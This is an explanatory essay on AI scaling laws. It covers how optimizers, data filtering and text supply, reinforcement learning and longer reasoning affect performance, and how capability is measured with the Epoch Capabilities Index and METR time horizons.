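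Most later evidence supports this. According to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), the new optimizer Muon is 40% more compute-efficient than the standard AdamW across scales. That gain is valuable to a developer, but with compute growing 5x a year, it equals only two and a half months of compute growth.

The exceptions come from artificial or unusually well-understood problems. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) compared optimizers on a simplified regression task with statistics similar to those of language. The exponent for model size was 0.12 with ordinary gradient descent and 0.31 with an optimizer that takes account of the curvature of the loss. At those exponents, halving the loss would take a model 320 times larger with gradient descent but only 9 times larger with the other optimizer. Ramani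 and Jain note signs that this advantage shrinks in large language models. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites models of the forces between atoms, where building the symmetries of the physics into the network changed the exponents. It also cites artificial languages with a strict hierarchy, where convolutional networks, whose structure mirrors that hierarchy, had a better exponent than transformers.

In these last two cases, researchers knew the structure of the problem and could build it into the network. Nobody has a comparable description of natural language. A larger exponent for language models is still possible, but the record since 2017 gives little reason to forecast one.

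### Choosing the training data

Choosing which pages of text to train on might change the law more than redesigning the network, because a random extra page mostly repeats what the model has already learned. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) showed in theory that, with a good enough ranking of which examples to discard, error could fall exponentially with the size of the remaining dataset instead of as a power law. It also reports that error fell faster than a power law in image classifiers.

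The obstacle to beating the power law by pruning data is ranking the examples. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example and keep the best are unsuited to keeping 30% of the data or less, so they cannot beat the power law. For text, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that filtering helps mainly by removing bad pages, because small sets of excellent pages lack diversity.

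In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that even the benefit of filtering disappears with enough compute. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of random samples from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. On a sample of 670 million tokens, the unfiltered text gave worse results than all five filters at low compute, but better results than any of them at high compute. Sufficiently large models even benefited from additional pages whose words they had shuffled.

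Filtering thus improves the constant for a developer with more text than compute, but the improvement fades as compute grows. Mohri and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating from their samples, that training on the whole collection of 240 trillion tokens could beat training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations, 1.7 million times Chinchilla's budget. Developers have good reason to keep filtering below that level of compute.

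### Running out of text

The Chinchilla formula assumes that the supply of fresh text grows along with compute. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that the internet holds 200–500 trillion tokens. By the refitted formula, a compute-optimal training run would need that much text at 1.7 × 10²⁸ to 1.1 × 10²⁹ operations. If compute started at Chinchilla's budget in 2022 and grew 5x a year, it would reach that range between 2028 and 2030.

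This date depends on what counts as usable text. If filters leave only a tenth of the text, the limit arrives about three years earlier. One heavily filtered dataset contains only 3.8 trillion tokens, while a trillion-parameter model needs about 20 trillion at 20 tokens per parameter. Training on more tokens per parameter uses up the supply sooner.

Developers can train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues found diminishing returns after about four passes, according to Mohri and colleagues. If four passes were as good as four times as much text, repetition would postpone the limit by just under two years.

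Researchers disagree about how many more times text can usefully be repeated. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the skill account and argues that repeating text adds no new examples of rare skills, so the amount of unique text limits how many skills even a very large model can learn. Liu and Gore think training is limited by the number of steps rather than by unique data, and that repeated text could supply more steps once the collection is large and diverse enough. In Mohri's experiments, the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, was still improving after about 150 passes over its sample of 670 million tokens. But a model that small can memorise little of its sample, and larger models are more likely to overfit, which means learning details of the training text that make them worse at predicting new text.

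Text written by AI systems, such as the children's stories GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for TinyStories, could also add to the supply. The exponents of Cagnetta and colleagues imply that halving the reducible loss takes about 42 times more text on TinyStories and 140 times more on Wikipedia. The stories are easier to learn because they are simpler, and a low loss on them does not imply a low loss on encyclopedia articles. If the skill account is right, synthetic text helps most when it contains more examples of rare skills than the web does. A model that lacks a skill cannot reliably write correct examples of it, so its examples would need an outside check, such as running the programs it writes.

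Running out of fresh text would not stop progress immediately. At 200 trillion tokens, the data term in the refitted formula is 0.012 nats, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla. Larger models could still lower the loss towards the limit set by the data. But the runs used to fit the formula had at most 500 billion tokens, so this estimate extrapolates to 400 times as much data.

### Beyond the fitted range

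The theories predict similar losses for moderate increases in scale. A thousandfold increase in compute would cut Chinchilla's reducible loss from 0.157 nats to 0.046 under the refitted exponent and to 0.050 under Liu and Gore's. A developer who keeps the same methods and kind of text can expect a loss close to the curve.

Further out, uncertainty about the irreducible loss becomes a serious problem, because a curve can fit every existing run well and still be wrong about how much improvement remains. Schaeffer and colleagues found that shifting the parameter count used for every Chinchilla model by up to 40 million in either direction moved the fitted irreducible loss between 1.565 and 1.897 nats. That range is twice Chinchilla's entire reducible loss, though the test is extreme, since the smallest model has only 42 million parameters.

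The slope may also change. *Coupled Scaling* notes that measured curves sometimes bend, or follow one power law and then another. Sharma and Kaplan suggest this could happen if data varies slightly in many additional directions that only very large models can distinguish. Once only those directions are left to learn, the dimension rises and the loss falls more slowly. Existing fits cannot rule this out, because the effect would not appear in smaller models.

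Extrapolation is least informative about untried methods. The curve gives the compute needed to reach a given loss with the methods used in the fitted runs, which is an upper bound on the compute needed with better ones. A forecast that progress must slow because each halving takes 49 times more compute therefore also needs an estimate of how fast better methods will lower K.

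## Scaling by reinforcement learning and by longer reasoning

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's scaling laws describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token. Since late 2024, much of the progress in AI has come from using compute to train pretrained models further with reinforcement learning and to let them reason longer before they answer. Longer reasoning increases inference compute, which is the compute used to run a finished model. Scores rise fairly smoothly with the compute used for each method, but neither method has a scaling law as well tested as Hoffmann's.

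### Training on checked answers

In typical reinforcement learning, the model writes 16 solutions to the same maths problem and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the tokens in correct solutions more probable and those in wrong solutions less probable. The size of the adjustment depends on how far a solution's score is from the group's average. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right one has three times the weight of each wrong one. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the problem has no effect. This method requires problems with answers that a program can check, but not worked solutions written by people.

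Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) to look for a law. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 maths problems. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training, and after every 100 training steps the model attempted each of these 16 times. The share of correct attempts, or pass rate, followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute:

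R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness. The formula is easier to interpret in another form:

(R − R₀)/(A − R) = (C/C_mid)^B

The left side is the gain so far divided by the gain still to come, and this ratio follows a power law. In the longest run, B was 1.70, so doubling the compute multiplied the ratio by about 3.2. A run halfway to its ceiling would be 76% of the way there after one doubling and 91% after two. Pretraining improves much more slowly but for much longer. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, doubling the compute removes only 12% of the reducible loss.

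To test the S-curve, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, leaving out the first 1,500 hours. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 64.5% and closely predicted the second half. An ordinary power law fitted to the same data had a ceiling of 100%, which was clearly wrong. When they started the fit at 5,000 hours, the power law's ceiling dropped to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%.

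The forecast was good, but compute only doubled between the end of the fit and the end of the run, whereas Hoffmann's team extrapolated almost 200-fold to Chinchilla. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and the model trained on that collection several times. The ceiling of 64.5% therefore applies to one model, one method and one set of problems.

Changing any of these can move the ceiling. In one set-up, calculating the network's final layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer solutions slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, and a much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Some methods that were ahead when little compute had been used had lower ceilings and later fell behind. Developers can use the formula to see when a method is nearing its ceiling, but not to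 predict the ceiling of a method nobody has tried.

### Forecasts outside the training set

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested similar forecasts on tasks unlike the training problems. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths alone and, in a separate run, on maths and coding. After 200 steps they fitted an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then continued training to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, the maths run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened as the S-curve predicted.

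The forecasts were accurate for maths and for average scores, but less so for coding and planning. A good fit early in training is thus weak evidence about whether a ceiling is near. Cheng and colleagues cite a report by Meta on its model Muse Spark, in which training scores rise in a straight line against the logarithm of training steps, but that line could be the middle of an S-curve.

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning reduced the average number of different strategies the model used per question from 3.24 to 2.66. On several maths tests, the trained model solved more problems at the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, so it had become less likely to find some rare solutions. But on a task called BoxNet, first-attempt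 success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Even that gain could come from making rare strategies more common. If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing strategies more common, its performance ceiling depends heavily on pretraining, which would help explain why the larger model in Khatri and colleagues' study did so much better.

Public evidence covers few of the leading models. OpenAI released no details of how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, according to Khatri and colleagues. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed more about R1-Zero, whose reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Developers often keep their training curves confidential, so outsiders cannot check how close the largest runs are to a ceiling.

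### What equal gains cost

When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, one against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute. The compute axes were logarithmic and had no numbers, but Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), estimated from their spacing that each chart covered a factor of about 100 in compute. Over that range, more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord found almost the same slope for inference in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model.

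A straight line on such a chart means equal gains in score require equal multiples of compute. On the inference line, each 10-point gain takes 2.15 times as much compute. The reinforcement learning line is half as steep, so the same gain takes 4.6 times as much. The table follows both lines from 20% to 80%, with compute set to 1 at the start.

| Score | Inference compute | Reinforcement learning compute |
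|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 22 |
| 50% | 10 | 100 |
| 60% | 22 | 460 |
| 70% | 46 | 2,200 |
| 80% | 100 | 10,000 |

If answering a question costs 10 cents at a score of 20%, it costs $10 at 80%. Going from 20% to 30% adds 12 cents, while going from 70% to 80% adds more than $5. The figures for reinforcement learning extend beyond the range of the o1 chart, but Ord found a similar slope in a later OpenAI chart, where about 10,000 times more training raised the score from 26% to 88%.

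The line cannot stay straight as the score approaches 100%. If the odds of a correct answer keep growing at the rate seen between 20% and 80%, getting from 80% to 95% takes 13 times as much inference compute, compared with about three times as much if the line stayed straight.

Newer systems' scores also level off as they use more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) plots the scores of many models on several benchmarks against the number of tokens they used. Among models released in the same half-year, the gain from additional tokens shrank as token use grew, and scores eventually stopped rising. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and could usually benefit from more tokens, but the gain per token showed no consistent trend. Each point on the curves is an average of the ten best models at that level of token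 use, so the curves also reflect other differences between those models.

A cleaner comparison in the same analysis uses two OpenAI models from the same family, released on the same day. The larger one used nine times more training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much per additional token, but on another benchmark the smaller model gained more. The general shape of the curve is consistent, but developers have to measure its slope and plateau for each model and task because they can't get them from a general formula like Chinchilla's.

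### Trading training for inference

Training compute and inference compute both raise scores, so a developer can often use less of one by using more of the other. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated how much of one can replace the other in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, before reasoning models existed. They based their estimates on techniques such as searching through possible moves in a game and sampling many answers to the same question.

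| Type of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no specific facts or skills | 10–100x | about 10 |
| Reasoning in steps, or tasks that split into easier parts | 100–1,000x | about 100 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000–1,000,000x | 1,000–10,000 |

The last row depends on how repeated attempts raise the chance of success. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts, and is almost certain to solve it at least once in 1,000. Repeated attempts are useful only if something can pick out the correct one, such as a set of tests for a computer program. Villalobos and Atkinson found such large savings only in coding and formal mathematics.

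Ruiloba Portilla's data give a similar rate for reasoning models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with around 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. That is a 14-fold reduction, although the accompanying text gives it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold.

Whether it is worth trading training compute for inference compute depends on how often people use the model. Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10²³ operations to train and uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ to write 1,000 tokens, at two operations per parameter per token. Suppose a developer could match it with a tenth of the training compute and 30 times the inference compute per answer. After about 130 million answers of that length, the extra inference would cancel out the saving in training compute. More training would therefore suit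 a company with many customers, while more inference would suit a laboratory that wants a few thousand very good answers. Villalobos and Atkinson point out that AI companies could use models boosted by extra inference compute to speed up their own research before the public can afford such performance.

The trade also has limits. Once a model's score has levelled off, further reasoning cannot replace a better-trained model.

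### Ord's argument and Epoch AI's reply

Ord argued in 2025 that the gains from reasoning models are expensive and partly one-time. He attributed most of the improvement in the first such models to longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example. Reinforcement learning made this possible and added only around 1% to the cost of training, but the longer reasoning makes each use of the model more expensive.

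The argument treats the scale-up of reinforcement learning as a one-time opportunity. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny fraction of training, so early increases added little to the total compute. The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and increases reinforcement learning compute tenfold at each step.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
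| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5x |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2x |

Ord estimates that each step gives about the same gain, roughly 15 points on AIME, but the last step takes far more compute than the first. A chart from the company xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had already reached the third row in July 2025. Each new GPT generation took about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Ord estimates that achieving the same improvement through reinforcement learning would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. He concluded that developers might no longer be able to make models more intelligent by adding compute, and might only be able to give them more time to reason.

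Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer reasoning useful, and that harder tasks often need more steps. Its main objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, by very roughly 5–10x a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to about 5x a year.

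Other estimates of the fall in cost are higher but less reliable. Ruiloba Portilla found a median fall of 73x a year across a collection of benchmarks, but a weighted average of the same data gives 32,000x, or 27x without one group of outliers. Epoch AI earlier found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell by 9x to 900x a year. It now considers those figures poor evidence about reasoning models, which differ greatly in how many tokens they use. Even 5–10x may be too high for practical work, because small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

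Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000, since Ord had to read the slopes from a few points on charts without numbers. It notes that the best method in Khatri's study improved more than twice as steeply as a common older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1. This weakens Ord's estimate, but Khatri's curves also level off, and a steeper curve may reach its ceiling sooner. The estimate of a million is weaker still because it comes from multiplying several rough exchange rates. The rising cost in the table above is better supported, because it follows from reinforcement learning's growing share of training compute and doesn't depend on the gain from each step.

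On inference, the two sides are mostly describing different costs. Epoch AI is right that a fixed capability soon becomes cheaper, while Ord is concerned with the cost of the best performance available at any time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell, but the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. Ord's conclusion that developers can only pay for longer reasoning looks too strong, since newer models in Ruiloba Portilla's data score higher with the same number of tokens. The data do not show how much of that improvement is due to reinforcement learning.

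Prices may also fall more slowly than costs if chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. If prices did fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, then after two to three years, reasoning 100 times longer would cost what the original length costs now. A user with a fixed budget could then gain 21 to 30 points a year on a test like AIME, until the score levelled off.

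## From falling loss to growing capability

Developers can forecast a large model's loss from small ones, but their customers want to know whether the model will write working software or pass a medical exam. The best-known attempt to forecast both loss and ability is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to their results, and extended the curve to the amount of compute planned for GPT-4. The small models each used at most a ten-thousandth of that compute, but the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the forecast soon after GPT-4's training started, without using partial results from that run.

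OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. The quantity that roughly followed a power law was the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems:

−mean(log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

A typical pass rate of 1% makes the left side of the equation 4.6. If compute then grows by equal multiples, each large enough to halve the left side, the pass rate rises from 1% to 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. The pass rate therefore rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even though its logarithm follows a smooth law.

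OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of this forecast and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups and too high for the easiest. But the method only works on problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because the logarithm of the pass rate can't be estimated when every attempt fails. It therefore can't predict when a model will first solve a problem that every smaller model has failed. On another test, Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI gave no advance forecast for GPT-4's most striking result, a score around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%.

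### Abilities that appear suddenly

An ability is called emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted it. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then clearly above it at about 2 × 10²² operations. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance, and GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with about five times more compute and no major change of architecture. If research skills can emerge in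 the same way, AI's contribution to its own development might jump with little warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps come from how researchers score answers. Many tests give credit only for an exact match, so a model has to get every token right. If it gets each token right with probability p, it gets an n-token answer right with probability pⁿ. In the example below, every tenfold increase in compute halves the loss on the answer tokens, which is faster than in pretraining but just as smooth.

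| Compute | Loss per token (nats) | Chance of each token being right | Exact match, 10 tokens | Exact match, 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 2.0 | 14% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 10x | 1.0 | 37% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100x | 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 1,000x | 0.25 | 78% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 10,000x | 0.125 | 88% | 29% | 2% |
| 100,000x | 0.063 | 94% | 54% | 15% |
| 1,000,000x | 0.031 | 97% | 73% | 39% |

A developer who had trained only the first three models and tested them on 100 questions with ten-token answers might well have seen no correct answers, even though the chance of getting each token right more than quadrupled across those models.

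Some of the cases Wei and colleagues collected fit this explanation well. GPT-3 learned three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters but four- and five-digit addition only at 175 billion, as expected if longer answers need higher accuracy per digit. The GPT-3 family also had no model between those two sizes, so even a gradual improvement there would look like a jump. Wei and colleagues had themselves raised the problem of exact-match scoring. On six tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores were still close to chance.

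They also pointed out that jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, where the answer may be a single letter and errors cannot compound, which is a reason to doubt that scoring explains everything. Accuracy on these tests still has a threshold, because the model gets credit only if it rates the right option above all the others. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) therefore replaced accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability the model gives the right option and the Brier score, which is the squared error of its probabilities. On two sets of exam questions, one of them MMLU, both measures started to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, just as accuracy did.

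A smooth fall in loss on the correct answers doesn't necessarily show that a model is gradually learning to answer the questions. Suppose a model first gives each of the letters A to D a probability of 1%, then learns that the answer must be one of them and gives each 25%. The loss on the correct letter falls from 4.6 to 1.4 nats, although the model is no better at choosing between the letters. This loss also leaves out how probability is spread over the wrong options. If the right option rises from 10% to 20% while a wrong one rises from 5% to 30%, the loss improves but the model's answer becomes wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this shifting probability on wrong options as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict.

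Jumps also appear when researchers train the same model repeatedly from different random starting points. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models on addition and scored each by its loss on its hardest token, a continuous measure. The scores still formed two separate groups instead of spreading out evenly. If the share of successful runs grows gradually with model size, average performance over many runs rises smoothly, but a developer who trains only one model at each size may see a jump.

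The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, since sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics and inside networks during training. That seems right, because the metric explanation is convincing for long answers that must match exactly but much less so for multiple-choice tests. Sudden learning is also compatible with smooth scaling laws. In Michaud and colleagues' account, a network learns each skill abruptly while its average loss can still fall smoothly.

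### How often task scores follow a smooth law

Well-known examples of emergence do not show how common irregular scaling is. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined this using an earlier study's results on 46 tasks. It counted a task as predictable if its score followed a straight line against a simple transformation of pretraining loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this criterion. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, were very noisy or showed no trend.

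The 61% figure comes from one set of experiments, and the same task can behave differently in another. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in the earlier study but followed a clear scaling law in a second one, which differed in details like the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Some of the 61% may therefore reflect poor measurement. Even so, a developer forecasting a particular ability cannot assume that it will scale smoothly.

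*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities whenever they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. Loss then determines capability, but developers may still not know what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has reached. The finding applies only to pretraining on fixed data. Reinforcement learning can raise a maths score without making the model better at predicting web pages, so pretraining loss is a poor guide to how capable a modern reasoning model is.

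### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Averaging over many tests smooths out the irregularities of single tasks, but each test is useful only for a while. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both score close to zero on FrontierMath, and the best current models would all get nearly everything right on an old test such as WinoGrande. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines tests of different difficulty into one score per model, so researchers can compare models that never took the same test.

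Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that the score of a model on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-curve from 0 to 100%, and α sets how steep it is for each benchmark. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. In the original study, GPT-4's capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 would score 88%. Ho and colleagues worked backwards from 1,324 actual scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fitted them best. They did not use release dates or training compute.

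Many sets of numbers fit equally well. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The zero point and unit size are therefore arbitrary, as in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1, while the published ECI uses larger numbers. We can say that OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but not that GPT-5 is 1.66 times as capable as GPT-4.

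A single capability score also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses on different kinds of task. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their scores predicted, and worse on one that uses images. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, since few models have scored well on them yet.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (2.72), or 4.5 points per doubling and 15 points per tenfold increase. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 1 point above Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The ECI rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude, so if compute grew 5x a year, the ECI would rise by about 10.5 points every year.

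However, models trained with more compute are usually newer and use better methods, so the slope probably includes some of the gains from those methods. To avoid this, Ho and colleagues compared models within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, with each generation trained using a single recipe. On average, ten times more compute added 0.39 units on their original scale, or 37% of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The figures for the three generations ranged from 0.28 to 0.46, and each generation had only four models, so the true slope remains uncertain.

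### METR's time horizon

METR ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled human, which gives a scale with a familiar unit. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes, the original study combined three sets of technical tasks, from single steps lasting 1 to 30 seconds to research problems that occupy an expert for eight hours. METR records which tasks a model completes and fits an S-curve, called a logistic curve, to its success rate:

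success rate = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, β is the steepness and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds, GPT-4 about five minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 50 minutes.

Suppose that a model has a horizon of one hour and that its odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. It then completes 33% of two-hour tasks, 67% of half-hour tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks of 36 seconds or less. Task length here is the time a person needs, so the model may finish a one-hour task in a few minutes. METR's result does not mean that the model can work unsupervised for an hour on anything.

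The tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR rated their messiness on a scale from 0 to 16, on which writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Its two sets of longer tasks averaged 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Second Thoughts argues that AI ability at messier work may be lower and may improve at a different rate.

METR's formula is almost the same as the one behind the ECI. The logarithm of human time takes the place of difficulty, and the logarithm of the horizon takes the place of capability. If the two yardsticks measure similar abilities, the ECI should therefore rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the horizon. Ho and colleagues tested this by fitting a line to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and checking it on the others. On their original scale, they found

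time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

and the correlation was strong, with an R² of 0.85.

### The same models on two yardsticks

Because the formula is exponential, each equal step in capability multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The table's horizons for five OpenAI models are calculated with this formula, not measured by METR. The last three models used their high reasoning setting.

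| Model | Capability | Gain over previous model | Converted horizon | Gain over previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | | 4 minutes | |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 0.17 | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 0.51 | 46 minutes | 39 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 0.23 | 108 minutes | 62 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.14 | 181 minutes | 73 minutes |

The step to GPT-5 is the smallest on the capability scale but the largest in minutes. Progress since o1 therefore appears to have slowed on the first measure but to be still speeding up on the second.

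Long trends can also look linear or exponential depending on the measure. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, which is a straight line on a capability chart. Converted into task length, the same progress is exponential growth of 7.6x a year, or a doubling about every four months.

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the one before. On the capability scale, however, the LLaMA slope gives the same gain of 0.39 units for each tenfold increase. Each increase also multiplies the horizon by 4.2, which would take a model from 10 minutes to 42 minutes, then to nearly 3 hours and then to 12 hours. The horizon therefore grows roughly as compute to the power 0.62, with a range of 0.44 to 0.74 across the three LLaMA generations. These figures are rough and combine fits from different sets of models, but they show why the small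 exponents of the loss laws cannot settle whether AI progress must slow down.

The near-straight line of the ECI also depends on the S-curve that Ho and colleagues chose to connect capability with benchmark scores. Stretching the upper part of the scale and adjusting the curves to match would fit the scores exactly as well, but the line would then curve upward. Time horizons have a more concrete unit, but Todd reports the view that going from several weeks of work to several months may need little extra skill. If so, equal gains in skill will not always multiply the horizon by the same factor.

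### What does not depend on the scale

A sudden change in the pace of progress survives a change of scale. Let C(t) be capability at time t, and let f be any smooth conversion to another scale on which better models still score higher. By the chain rule, the pace on the new scale is

f′(C) × dC/dt

C is the same just before and just after a break, so f′(C) is too, and it cancels when we divide the new pace by the old. If progress on the ECI suddenly doubles in speed, its speed also doubles at that moment on every other smooth scale. Ho and colleagues found such a break in April 2024, when the pace rose 1.95-fold. They compare it with METR's finding that the horizon's doubling time had fallen from seven months to four, a 1.75-fold increase in pace. A flaw in one measure, such as a batch of unusually easy new tasks, could produce a false break, but probably not the same one in both measures.

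Gradual bending, by contrast, depends on the unit, because any steadily rising curve can be converted to some unit in which it is straight. Calling AI progress linear or exponential therefore means little without a unit and a reason to care about it. Task length, for example, matters to an employer who pays by the hour.

Claims about a fixed level of ability also hold on every scale. The date when a model first matched GPT-4 and the compute needed to match it are the same on all of them, so algorithmic efficiency is a safer basis for measuring acceleration than an index.

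Cunningham and colleagues point out that the strength of a feedback loop also does not depend on the scale used to measure capability. Their value of 6.5 is the elasticity of capability with respect to compute, where capability is defined as e raised to the power of the ECI. If they doubled every ECI score, the elasticity would be 13, but each point would represent half as much improvement and add half as much to research, so the product of the two effects would stay the same.

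## Growth in training compute and investment

The ECI rises by about 10.5 points a year as long as compute keeps growing 5x a year, according to the slope that Cunningham and colleagues estimated. How long developers can sustain that growth depends on money, chips and electricity.

According to Epoch AI, the training compute of notable AI models grew 4.1x a year from 2010 to May 2024. Growth among the ten largest models slowed to about 4.2x a year around 2018. The training compute of language models as a group grew 9.5x a year from 2017, partly because they started small. For the largest language models, it has grown about 5x a year since 2020, when they caught up with the largest models in other fields. Epoch AI summarizes the overall trend as 4–5x a year, a rate at which a thousandfold increase takes 4.3 to 5 years.

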